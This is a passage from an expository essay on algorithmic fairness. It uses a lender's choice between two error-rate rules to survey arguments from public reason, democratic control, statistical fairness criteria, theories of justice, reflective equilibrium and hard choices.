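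Binns answers the objection that such justification is redundant because democratic laws already regulate lenders. He argues that legislators cannot foresee everything a system will do, and that having to justify a particular system forces its owner to spell out its goals and limits.

Public reason would exclude some justifications the lender might offer, but it would probably allow both of the lender's rules. The principles behind them, that a flag should mean the same thing whoever gets it and that reliable people should have the same chance of a loan, are both based on equality, and neither depends on a controversial doctrine. Binns leaves equal citizens to work out exactly what the shared principles are through reflection, and says private companies may face weaker demands than governments.

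Work on AI alignment, which asks what values should guide an AI system's behaviour, takes the same approach. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, reject two popular targets for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because they think both give too little guidance to systems that many parties use in many settings, and are usually justified on the wrong kind of grounds. They argue that AI should instead follow principles that result from fair processes and meet a standard of public justification, and that this produces a fuller set of principles, which can vary with context.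 For the lender, that would mean looking for a principle specific to credit decisions, and accepting that a hospital or a court might properly use another metric.

These views leave open whether the lender must talk to its applicants or may work out on its own what they could accept. Henselmans and colleagues discuss the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who contrasts solitary reasoning with giving reasons to the people affected, who can contest them. They also describe a recent proposal for AI systems to anticipate those people's objections through simulation, but note that current simulations fall short on contested ethical questions. A simpler reason for the lender to talk to applicants is that its managers might have predicted the complaint from reliable applicants in A, but would probably not have thought of the former defaulter's warning.

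### The argument from domination

Some defenders of democratic control think affected people should have a say even if it does not improve the result. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, base this view on how people ought to relate to one another. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who holds that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no corresponding power. She contrasts this with oppression, in which institutions stop people from developing their abilities or expressing their experience.

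The argument is that systems such as credit scoring and welfare checks shape what people can do. If people have no control over these systems, the operators dominate them, however good the decisions are. Avoiding domination therefore requires democratic control. On this view, a lender that secretly adopted the ideal rule would still wrong its applicants.

Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that affected groups, especially those already oppressed, need representation, and that their views must carry real weight. Amsterdam's Participation Council met the first requirement to some extent but not the second, because officials could go ahead despite its objection to the whole project. A simple majority vote would not be enough either, since the majority could ignore a minority altogether.

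The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has criticised such proposals. One of his objections is that democratic states already govern AI through their laws. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. If a law required AI-generated text to carry a watermark, that wouldn't mean voters had decided that companies may replace translators with AI. This reply is convincing where legislators never considered the issue. But legislators sometimes leave a choice to companies on purpose, and then a lender that picks its own rule is using a freedom that a democratic process gave it.

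Himmelreich also objects that participation takes time and money, which the most marginalised people lack, so those who turn up will be unrepresentative. Wielinga and Buijsman worry too that institutions may exploit participants by using their knowledge to make a profitable system run more smoothly. They suggest paying participants and letting them concentrate on governing a system instead of helping to design it. Payment would help an applicant who has to miss work to attend the lender's panel, but not someone too ill to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that decision-makers must find other ways to learn what such people need.

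His third objection is that critics are usually reacting to unjust results, such as discriminatory hiring, which democracy may not fix. Wielinga and Buijsman think effective representation of oppressed groups would probably help, but they think the case for democracy should not depend on this. Their view is not purely procedural, because they hold that outcomes must also be compatible with people relating to one another as equals. On this view, a properly elected panel could still adopt an unjust rule.

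In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin distinguishes three senses of democratising AI, which are giving more people access to it, involving more people in developing it, and bringing it under democratic governance. She warns of "democracy washing", in which a vague use of the label deflects scrutiny. A lender could say that its app had democratised credit because anyone with a phone can apply, while giving applicants no influence over whom it refuses. She also notes that Himmelreich criticises direct and broad participation, which is only one form of democratic governance.

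### Is legitimacy enough when people dispute what is correct?

*From General Principles to Procedural Values* uses a criminal trial to separate legitimacy from correctness. People can accept a verdict of "not guilty" as legitimate after a fair trial, even if they believe the defendant did it. A defender of procedure can say the same about the lender's decision. The lender has to use some rule this year, people will still disagree next year, and without a fair procedure, whoever has power would impose their own opinion. An applicant who thinks the panel chose wrongly can still respect its decision and use the appeals process to try to change it.

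This is a strong argument about how people should treat a decision after it is made, but it is much less helpful to the people making it. A panel member choosing between Rule 1 and Rule 2 learns nothing from being told that either result would be legitimate. She has to ask which rule is fairer. In the trial, part of the reason to respect the verdict is that the jurors tried to work out whether the defendant was guilty. If they had voted for whichever verdict let them go home sooner, it would lose much of its authority, even if the court had followed every rule. The legitimacy of the panel's choice similarly depends on its members trying to get the answer right.

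Legitimacy also does not remove obligations to the people a decision harms. A court that convicts an innocent person after a fair trial has reason to release and compensate him once it learns the truth. The lender will not usually learn which refused applicants would have repaid, but it knows that under Rule 1 there are about 90 of them in A. Even if those people have reason to accept the panel's decision, the lender has reason to reduce their loss, for example by offering flagged applicants a smaller loan.

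## Whether moral philosophy can select a metric

A member of the lender's panel might turn to moral philosophy to decide whether Rule 1 (equal shares of correct flags) or Rule 2 (equal false positive rates) is fairer. Some philosophers try to remove the conflict by arguing that most of the competing metrics do not measure fairness. Others start from a theory of justice and work out which metric it supports.

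### People, coins and rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) examines eleven metrics that researchers have proposed as requirements of fairness. Hedden describes a plainly fair system and checks which metrics it violates, because fairness does not require a metric that a fair system can violate.

In his example, each person randomly receives a biased coin and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin's label correctly gives its chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the system uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

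Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the system violates ten of the eleven metrics:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
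| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate (share of heads missed) | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
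| Heads predictions per actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The system makes fewer mistakes in room A because the coins there have chances of heads further from 0.5, so their flips are easier to predict. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), which Hedden draws on, makes the related argument that definitions of fairness based on gaps in error rates have deep statistical limitations, even though people understandably take such gaps as a sign of a badly designed algorithm or bad data.

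Calibration is the only metric left, since coins labelled 0.75, for example, land heads 75% of the time. Hedden admits that not being ruled out by this example is not a positive argument for calibration. He adds that if the same score meant different probabilities in different groups, the system would seem to treat people differently because of their group.

A perfectly accurate predictor would do better than the coin reader but could still violate demographic parity. In the tax office example, it would flag 50% of A and 20% of B. This is a strong reason to deny that accurate predictions must satisfy demographic parity. It is a weaker objection to people who want parity in who gets loans or jobs as a remedy for past injustice, because they don't claim that the predictions are wrong.

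The coin example counts equally against both sides' metrics in the COMPAS dispute: equal false positive rates, which ProPublica looked for, and predictive parity, which Northpointe relied on. Neither of the lender's rules is fair just because it equalises its metric.

### From coins to people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that we can learn little about real systems from the example. You can measure a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, and the result is a fact about that coin. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS relies on what similar defendants did. Viganò and her co-authors think this difference matters morally. Suppose a car insurer sets a woman's premium using the accident records of other people her age. She can object that she is paying for their driving, which she could not do if the insurer used only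 her own record.

The principle behind her complaint, that people should be treated as individuals, is not absolute. A doctor in an emergency may have to rely on statistics about similar patients to save someone's life. But if predictions from other people's data need a justification, part of it could be that the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Fairness might then require equal error rates for these predictions, even though it does not for coins. Viganò and colleagues think Hedden's conclusion mistakenly extends what holds for one kind of prediction to another.

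The logic is sound, but a second version of the example is harder to answer. Hedden asks readers to imagine any perfectly calibrated algorithm that predicts, say, loan defaults from ordinary information about people. Such an algorithm could have learned from other people's records. If people are randomly assigned to rooms, error rates may still differ between the rooms, but nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. Learning from other people's data therefore can't be enough to make equal error rates a requirement.

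A better reply applies the point about whales to groups instead of data. Hedden accepts that race and gender, unlike rooms, have been grounds for oppression and influence how people behave. Fairness might therefore require equal error rates between men and women, even if not between random rooms. The random draw also gives everyone the same chance of ending up in either room, whereas honest taxpayers in A had no equal chance of being in B. Before the draw, the expected error rates for the rooms are therefore equal, so a metric applied to the whole process would show no unfairness.

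The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a more modest use of error rates. According to Hedden, her 2020 article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In her view, a system should not err towards suspicion in one group and leniency in another. She treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, not as unfairness in itself, which is compatible with Hedden's argument.

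In Setting 1, the ratio is 1 in A and 0.25 in B, which would give an investigator reason to ask whether the tax office is quicker to suspect members of A. If she found that the office used one cut-off for everyone and that the gap came from different base rates, the evidence of bias would be weaker. In Setting 2, A's ratio falls to 0.1, so by the same test, the office would seem too lenient towards A.

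Calibration has critics too. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary contexts such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. For example, if recruits from one university outperformed recruits from another who had the same interview scores, few would conclude that the interviews had been unfair to either group.

Calibration can also conflict with the idea that a system should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. A score can be calibrated within each room only if it depends on the room. Hedden would rather use group membership than give up calibration, whereas Amsterdam deliberately left nationality out of its model. People who reject the other ten metrics may therefore still face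 a conflict between these two ideas of fairness.

### Fair predictions and fair decisions

Even if Hedden is right, the lender still has to decide whom to refuse. His argument is mainly about predictions, and he notes that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. He compares the problem with a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. He thinks it would be better for a city to charge everyone and cut income tax for low earners than to exempt poor drivers. Similarly, a society can use the fairest and most accurate predictions it has and address inequality elsewhere.

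"Elsewhere" includes the decision itself. Hedden's list of remedies includes reparations, tax reform and separate cut-offs for different groups, and the lender would implement Rule 2 by setting a separate cut-off for A. A lender that accepted his whole argument could therefore keep a calibrated score and adopt either rule. Hedden also accepts that there may be good reason to modify a fair algorithm when better remedies are politically impossible.

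His argument does help the panel by showing that a gap in error rates does not prove unfairness. But members who want to know whether a reliable applicant's loan is worth €9,000 will have to look for an answer in a theory of how to distribute benefits and burdens.

### Which assumption leads to which metric

Most theories of justice include some version of equality of opportunity. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, express it as a formula. A person's advantage is what she gets from a decision minus what she should get given the factors she is accountable for, such as her qualifications. Opportunity is equal if people who are alike in those factors have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their sex, race or family background.

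This condition has two versions. In the Rawlsian version, "alike" means having the same absolute level of effort or talent. In the luck egalitarian version, which aims to remove the effects of luck, it means having the same level relative to others in similar circumstances. Suppose Alice has five years of education, Anna three, Ben seven and Bob five. On the Rawlsian version, Alice should have the same job prospects as Bob, because both have five years. On the luck egalitarian version, she should have the same prospects as Ben, because each is the best educated of their sex.

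Different metrics follow from different assumptions about what people deserve and what matters to them:

| Metric | What a loan applicant deserves depends on | What matters to the applicant | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Nothing (everyone deserves the same) | Whether she gets the loan | Rawlsian |
| Equal true and false positive rates | Whether she would repay | Whether she gets the loan | Rawlsian |
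| Equal accuracy | Nothing (everyone deserves the same) | Whether the prediction about her is wrong | Rawlsian |
| Equal predictive values | What the system predicts | Whether she would in fact repay | Luck egalitarian |

Each of the lender's two rules meets only part of a condition in the table, but the reasoning still applies. Rule 2 fits the assumption that everyone who would repay has an equal claim to a loan. Rule 1 fits the assumption that the prediction reflects what an applicant deserves. That assumption is hard to accept when the system wrongly flags an applicant who would repay. Someone could defend Rule 1 on other grounds, for example that a flag should be equally strong evidence about every applicant, but this derivation gives it little support.

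The panel can also test these assumptions against the facts. If members of A default more often because employers lay them off first in a recession, then whether they repay depends partly on circumstance, and the assumption behind Rule 2 is doubtful too. Heidari and her co-authors warn that a metric whose assumptions do not hold can greatly harm a disadvantaged group, and they illustrate this with real data.

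However, the derivation starts only after someone has separated the factors people are accountable for from their circumstances. Heidari and colleagues leave that separation to experts and the people affected, and mention the economist John Roemer's proposal that societies should make it democratically. This leaves the most disputed moral question to a procedure. Once someone has answered it, the framework can show which metrics are consistent with the answer.

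### One theory, several metrics

Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, covers a wider range of theories. He treats correct and incorrect predictions as goods and harms to distribute, and asks what each theory implies:

- If designers are responsible mainly for what they intend, what matters is how often the system makes a prediction and how often that prediction is right. This supports demographic parity and predictive parity, with unequal error rates as a side effect.
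- If justice means protecting those whom a system makes worse off, a system that punishes people should have equal false positive rates, and one that helps people should have equal false negative rates.
- A libertarian theory that accepts existing inequalities, but forbids making them larger, allows error rates to differ by no more than base rates do.
- If people deserve to be judged on effort, those with equal records of effort should have equal chances.
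- Theories that judge actions by their consequences do not value equality between groups in itself. They weigh each kind of outcome and choose the system with the best results.

Leben's formula for the libertarian principle compares rates as proportions. In the tax office example, the base rates are 50% and 20%, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. In Setting 1 the false positive rates have a ratio of 4 to 1, so the system enlarges the existing inequality and fails. In Setting 2 the false positive rates are equal and the false negative rates are 50% and 20%, the same ratio as the base rates, so the system just passes. If the office compared gaps in percentage points instead, both settings would pass.

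Heidari and her co-authors reach a different conclusion about what libertarianism permits. They describe it as allowing a company to use any algorithm it likes, even one that considers race or gender, as long as it does not violate people's rights. The label "libertarian" covers more than one theory, so it does not determine whether Setting 1 is acceptable.

Lee, Floridi and Singh (2021), in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, also connect metrics with theories, but stress that the connections are loose. They link Rawls's idea of fair equality of opportunity to a family of metrics, including equal error rates and predictive parity. A panel that accepted his idea would still not know which of the lender's rules to choose. They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate effort from circumstances. Income, for example, depends on both, and a lender can hardly ignore it.

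Their alternative is to define success for the particular system, identify which inequalities and biases affect it, look for remedies (including non-technical ones), and then measure how well several models meet each ethical goal, using what they call "Key Ethics Indicators". In an example about US mortgages, one model made more credit available than another and refused black applicants less often, so a lender could rule out the worse model without settling any moral dispute. But of two other models, the more accurate one made the equivalent of $15.6 million more in loans available and refused black applicants 3.8 percentage points more often. The last step of the method is to choose the model that best reflects the decision-maker's values.

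### How much worse is a wrongful flag?

Theories about consequences can be more definite, because they turn the choice between Settings 1 and 2 into a calculation. Moving to Setting 2 avoids 75 wrongful flags but misses 150 more faulty returns. If a wrongful flag is w times as bad as a missed faulty return, total harm changes by 150 − 75w. Someone who wants to minimise total harm should therefore prefer Setting 2 if w is greater than 2, and Setting 1 if it is less than 2.

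A theory concerned with who bears the harm can reach a different answer from the same numbers. Suppose a wrongful inspection costs an honest taxpayer €1,000 in time, fees and worry, while a missed return costs the public €800, or €0.40 for each of 2,000 taxpayers. Judged by total cost, a wrongful inspection is only 1.25 times as bad as a missed return, but its whole cost falls on one person.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
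|---|---|---|
| Total harm | €252,000 | €297,000 |
| Average loss of honest taxpayers in A | €256 | €166 |
| Average loss of honest taxpayers in B | €106 | €166 |
| Loss of an honest taxpayer who is flagged | €1,056 | €1,116 |

Setting 1 does less total harm. But someone who prioritises the worst-off group would choose Setting 2, because it reduces the average loss of honest taxpayers in A by €90. Someone who wants honest people in both groups to bear equal burdens would also choose Setting 2.

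Giving priority to the worst-off individual favours Setting 1 again. The people who lose most in either setting are honest taxpayers who are wrongly flagged, and each of them loses €60 more in Setting 2 because the public loses more revenue. This would be true even if a wrongful inspection cost €100,000, since some people would still suffer one in Setting 2. Sparing 75 people a wrongful inspection therefore makes no difference under this rule, which seems a good reason to apply priority to groups or to people's risks instead.

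Even the total depends on a moral assumption. The calculation leaves out what people with undetected errors gain by paying too little tax. A utilitarian who counted those gains would consider missed cases much less harmful, while someone who believes people have no claim to such gains would leave them out.

Leben shows how a weight can also represent injustice. In his invented parole example, he assigns a value to each outcome, such as −200 for detaining a peaceful prisoner and −300 for releasing a dangerous one. He then multiplies the harm of wrongly detaining black prisoners and the benefit of rightly releasing them by 1.4, because unnecessary imprisonment perpetuates deprivation in black communities. With his values, it is better to detain a white prisoner if the risk of reoffending is above 33%, but a black prisoner only if it is above 41%. The weights therefore amount to separate cut-offs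 by race, which some people would call unfair in themselves. Leben bases the 1.4 on the ratio of reoffending rates in his example, but that ratio does not measure how much deprivation imprisonment causes.

### Priority to the worst-off

In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) thinks that surveys of many theories are too vague to help developers. In his view, developers should be able to use a theory to work out which metric to choose and why, or to establish that the remaining options are equally good. He therefore works out what one influential theory, Rawls's theory of justice, implies for fairness metrics.

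Rawls holds that positions in society should be open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and that other economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The second requirement is called the difference principle, and the first takes precedence over it. Buijsman derives a rule for each:

- If a decision controls access to positions in society, such as jobs or education, use demographic parity, usually among people who are alike in relevant ways.
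- Otherwise, choose whatever gives the worst-off group the highest absolute level of welfare. Start with the metric for the error that affects their welfare most.

For hiring, this broadly supports New York's use of selection rates. Rawls would allow natural talent to affect who gets a job, and Buijsman assumes that talent is equally distributed between groups, so truly equal opportunities would lead to roughly equal selection rates. For medical diagnosis, where the difference principle might apply, he expects missed illnesses to do more harm than false alarms, as long as doctors confirm a diagnosis before starting treatment. He would therefore equalise false negative rates.

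For loans, Buijsman recommends equal false positive rates, a metric that favours Rule 1 over Rule 2. In his example a positive decision is an approval, so a false positive is a loan that the borrower cannot repay. The lender's system would count this as a missed defaulter. Under Rule 1, a quarter of future defaulters in each group get a loan. Under Rule 2, half of those in A do, compared with a quarter in B.

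His underlying principle requires a further check because it concerns A's welfare, not equality with B. If a loan is again worth €5,000 to a reliable applicant and a default costs the borrower €8,000, Rule 2's 50 extra loans to reliable applicants and 50 extra defaults leave A as a whole €150,000 worse off, so Rule 1 is still better. If a default cost the borrower only €3,000, A would gain €100,000 and Rule 2 would be better, as long as A's members did not bear too much of the lender's extra costs.

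Buijsman discusses a real example of this problem, a model that researchers trained on US mortgage applications. Fairness techniques reduced the gap in approval rates from 17.4% to 1.46%, and the number of black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494. But the overall false positive rate rose by 362%, and the researchers did not report how many of the new loans to black applicants were unaffordable. Buijsman suspects that these applicants were worse off overall. If they were not worse off, he would accept the less accurate model.

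His approach gives the panel a clear instruction, but it may be hard to follow. The lender would need to know how loans and defaults affect people over many years, decide how to measure welfare, and identify the worst-off group. Buijsman wants developers to consider people of low socio-economic status as well as groups defined by race or gender. If the poorest applicants were in B, improving A's position would not be the right goal. Some decisions could fall under either rule. Health care, for example, affects both welfare and the ability to compete for jobs.

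The theory may also not apply to lenders at all, because Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society. Buijsman replies that companies are part of society, and that a society cannot realise these principles if only governments follow them. This reply is plausible if the lender is choosing between rules that cost about the same. It is less convincing if the lender has to give up €450,000, because taxes and welfare payments might help the worst-off more for the same money. Hedden prefers tax cuts to exemptions from a congestion charge for this reason.

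### From concept to conception to metric

Buijsman's derivation depends on Rawls, so a panel member who rejects Rawls has no reason to accept it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe a more general method that includes a way to justify the choice of theory. They distinguish the concept of fairness from specific conceptions of it, such as Rawls's.

The first step is to ask what purpose the concept serves in a given context and choose the conception that best serves it. They suggest, for instance, that fairness helps people live together in harmony and trust. The second step is to identify what matters under that conception, break it down into things people can measure, and justify the weight given to each.

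They illustrate the method with work on insurance by Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi. Insurance is a form of solidarity because it spreads costs among the people insured, but solidarity can be understood in at least two ways. Suppose young drivers average €900 a year in claims and older drivers €300, and the two groups are the same size. If people should share only the costs of chance, each driver pays their group's average, €900 or €300. This leads to a version of predictive parity, because everyone who pays the same premium has the same expected claims. If people should also share differences in risk, as in many health insurance schemes, everyone pays €600, which satisfies demographic parity.

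The second step gives clear results here, since each conception leads to its own metric, but the first step is harder. Someone who thinks car insurance exists to protect people from bad luck will let young drivers pay more, while someone who thinks it exists to let everyone afford to drive may not. A lender should focus more on missed defaulters if the point of assessing borrowers is to prevent unaffordable debt, and more on wrongful refusals if the point is to give reliable people access to credit. People who disagree about Rules 1 and 2 are likely to disagree about these purposes too.

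Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that Buijsman appealed to the influence of Rawls's theory rather than defending his choice of it, and they expect debates about the right conception to remain difficult in practice. As a pragmatic solution, they propose that assessors state which conception they have adopted and why. This statement is a form of documentation, but it records more than most model cards do, so a critic can see whether she disagrees with the purpose, the conception or the way the assessors turned that conception into a number.

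A single conception may also need several metrics. An employer that chose staff by lottery would satisfy demographic parity, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think most people would also want the procedure to consider merit. They suggest measuring whether the people selected go on to do the job well, so the metrics could again conflict.

### When the metric becomes a target

A well-justified metric may still not produce the results that justified it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that fairness metrics are particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They find that forcing a system to satisfy a metric often fails to produce the fair distribution that motivated it, and can harm the people the metric was meant to protect.

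They first ask when demographic parity would be justified. It would be, for example, if the groups have the same innate potential, unjust circumstances explain why they now differ, and a positive decision benefits everyone who receives it. Job interviews might meet these conditions if every applicant is qualified enough to benefit from one.

Enforcing demographic parity in preventive treatment can make an injustice worse. Suppose a disease will affect 200 of the 1,000 people in group A and 100 of the 1,000 in group B, and the groups differ only because people in A are too poor to eat well. The treatment has severe side effects, so it benefits only people who would otherwise become ill. The injustice seems to be a reason to enforce demographic parity, and a clinic that does so might treat 150 people in each group. Even with perfect predictions, 50 people in A would then go without treatment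 they need, and 50 healthy people in B would suffer the side effects without any benefit.

Equal error rates do not guarantee a fair distribution either, because the same kind of mistake can affect people differently. Weerts and colleagues observe that a loan may be worth more to groups with less money, and an unnecessary treatment may do more harm to people in poor health. The tax office could find that inspections are much worse for self-employed people, who lose income while they answer questions. If more of them were in A, an equal 5% risk of a wrongful flag would still burden A more.

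A system can also satisfy a metric without helping anyone. Instead of moving to Setting 2, the tax office could keep A's false positive rate at 20% and raise B's to the same level by inspecting another 120 honest people in B. Honest taxpayers in A would be no better off. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. Buijsman's rule avoids it because it depends on how well off the worst-off group is, but a tax office asked only to close the gap would have met its target.

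Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the debate about making algorithms fair is misdirected because their statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. That is too pessimistic about cases where the effects are easy to trace. The lender's error rates show how many reliable applicants it refuses, and it is possible to estimate how much a refusal harms them. But a lender that adopts a metric because a theory supports it has to check whether the expected benefits occur. If it chose Rule 1 to protect people in A from debt, it should find out whether the people it refused stayed out of debt or borrowed from a more expensive lender.

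## When moral theories disagree or no option is best

A lender's panel that turns to moral theory will find several theories that conflict. Someone who gives priority to the welfare of the worst-off may favour Rule 1 (equal shares of correct flags), because it keeps more people out of debts they cannot pay. Someone who thinks every reliable applicant has an equal claim to a loan will favour Rule 2 (equal false positive rates). The panel then has to choose a theory, which may be no easier than choosing a rule.

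### Two regresses

This difficulty can be turned into a general argument against relying on theory:

1. The metrics conflict, so the panel needs a reason from outside them to favour one.
2. A moral theory can supply that reason, but rival theories favour different metrics.
3. The panel therefore needs a reason to favour one theory, and it would be circular to take that reason from the theory itself.
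4. People can also dispute any principle for choosing between theories.
5. So the panel always has to make some judgement that no theory makes for it.

Using even a single metric requires several such judgements. Sahlgren (2023) argues in *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures* that a metric can guide action only if its users combine it with a substantive conception of fairness. They also need a threshold that separates acceptable gaps from unacceptable ones and, if they use several metrics, a rule for resolving conflicts, such as always putting one metric first. The lender could adopt such a rule, but it would still have to answer the original question of why equal precision should come before equal false positive rates.

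Defenders of procedure face the reverse of this argument. Suppose the lender lets a panel of ten applicants decide. If it allots seats in proportion to the number of applicants from each group, group A gets two and group B gets eight. If it gives the groups equal representation, each gets five. When members vote for their own group's interests, B wins on the first panel and the second panel is tied. The lender could ask all the applicants how to allot the seats, but it would first have to decide how to count their answers. At some point, someone has to appeal to a substantive value, such as protecting minorities or giving everyone an equal say, to explain why a procedure is fair.

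Both regresses refute the claim that theory or procedure could settle the choice without any independent judgement about what is fair. They don't show that theory or procedure is useless, because people can demand a further reason for any belief, including a scientific one. In practice, people stop asking when they no longer disagree. If everyone on the panel accepts that prejudice is no reason to refuse a loan, they don't need a theory to prove it.

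### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls described a way to justify moral views without deriving them from a first principle. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises whichever she is less sure of until they fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium.

Suppose one panel member starts from the principle that flags should be correct equally often in every group. She then imagines a group of 1,000 applicants, half of whom would default. A system could catch all 500 defaulters, wrongly refuse 300 of the 500 reliable applicants, and still have 62.5% of its flags correct, the same share as under Rule 1. She finds this intolerable, so she also requires that no group's reliable applicants face more than a 20% risk of refusal, a condition Rule 1 meets.

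Another member starts from the principle that false positive rates should be equal. She realises that the lender could satisfy this by levelling down, wrongly refusing another 225 people in B without helping anyone in A. She therefore revises her principle to require lowering the higher rate, and still prefers Rule 2.

Both members now have more defensible views, and neither needed a theory for choosing between theories. For each of them, the method stops the regress by replacing a chain of reasons with judgements that support one another. But they have reached different equilibria, so the panel still has no answer. People can also use the method to revise procedures, such as a voting rule that would let a majority shut out a minority, but others who start from different judgements may settle on a different rule.

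### Moral expertise

The lender could instead leave the decision to people who are better at moral reasoning. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that such people exist, because someone who understands moral concepts, is practised at spotting bad arguments, and has time to gather facts and think about them is more likely to reach a sound conclusion than someone without these advantages. Such a person could help the panel. For instance, Hedden's coin example shows that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates, which few applicants would work out for themselves.

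It is less clear that training improves people's underlying judgements. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. Moral experts are also hard to identify, because they cannot build up a record of correct verdicts as weather forecasters can.

Even if the lender could identify the experts, Estlund's point about the Pope would apply, because knowing better does not by itself give anyone the authority to decide. A surgeon knows more about an operation than her patient but still needs the patient's consent. Singer's defenders could reply that one lending rule has to cover everybody, so applicants cannot each decide for themselves as patients do. That is a good reason to make the decision collectively, but not to leave it to philosophers. The case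 for using them as advisers is much stronger, because they can expose contradictions and hidden assumptions while the panel still makes the decision.

### When neither rule is better

Perhaps the experts disagree because neither rule is fairer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) recommends calling values incommensurable when no common unit measures them. A choice between such values can still be easy. No unit measures both freedom from debt and equal treatment, but most people would accept one more default to avoid refusing everyone in A.

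In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues that hard choices have a different source, which is that the options are "on a par". This means that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She imagines choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie when only taste matters. You try both and find that neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you may still find that neither tastes better. In that case the original pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty, because if they had been, the improved pie would now taste better than the sorbet. Chang concludes from this small-improvement argument that the desserts are on a par.

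The lender's rules may be on a par too. Suppose a panel member knows all the facts and judges that neither rule is fairer. The lender then finds a way to reduce the number of people in A wrongly refused under Rule 1 from 90 to 88, with no other change. This makes Rule 1 fairer than before, so if the two rules had been equally fair, Rule 1 would now be fairer than Rule 2. But she still finds the choice just as hard.

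However, she may have failed to see which rule is fairer. People can be wrong about fairness in a way that they can hardly be wrong about which dessert tastes better to them. Chang replies that people can be practically certain that two options are not equal and that neither is better, but admits that this is harder when the stakes are high.

John Broome's alternative explanation is that the comparison is vague. A version of Rule 1 that caught the same defaulters but wrongly refused only 45 people in A would clearly be better than Rule 2, and one that wrongly refused 300 would clearly be worse. For some numbers in between, Broome would say it is neither true nor false that Rule 1 is better, just as it is neither true nor false that some small piles of sand are heaps. Chang would say it is false in these cases that either rule is better.

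Both views have problems. Broome relies on the principle that if it is false that A is better than B, but not false that B is better than A, then B is better. Critics have produced many counterexamples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Chang also argues that options on a par are comparable. Mozart is clearly more creative than some bad sculptor, and a series of small improvements leads from that sculptor to Michelangelo. If no small improvement can make two artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that "comparable" is vague too, so the argument resembles the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time.

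The panel can leave this dispute to philosophers, because both views have the same practical upshot. There is a range of cases in which no further facts would show that one rule is fairer than the other, and outside that range one rule is fairer.

### Committing to a rule

Chang thinks that when the reasons provided by the facts don't settle a choice, people can create new reasons by committing to an option. Goodman (2021) applies this to fairness in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that some conceptions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one, which an AI system can then apply. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's work on systems that recognise hard choices. A recruitment system of this kind would pass such a choice to a hiring committee, and the values the committee settled on would shape how the algorithm worked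 afterwards.

Commitment also protects the lender from a series of changes that each look reasonable but together leave everyone worse off. Suppose the lender starts with the improved Rule 1, switches to Rule 2 and then to the original Rule 1. If Rule 2 is on a par with both versions, each switch seems permissible. But the lender ends up wrongly refusing two more people than it did at the start, with no benefit in return.

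But a person who commits to a career mainly affects her own life, whereas a lender that commits to Rule 1 affects other people's. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore extend Chang's idea to groups of people with different interests and unequal power, and conclude that hard choices in system design are political. They expect such choices at four stages:

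- When developers define the system's purpose, they have to include enough people and still reach a decision. The lender might have to decide whether people who have defaulted should have a say.
- When they decide what to model, they can leave out something important or include something inappropriate. Data on seasonal work might help reliable applicants who miss payments in winter, but it might also stand in for membership of A.
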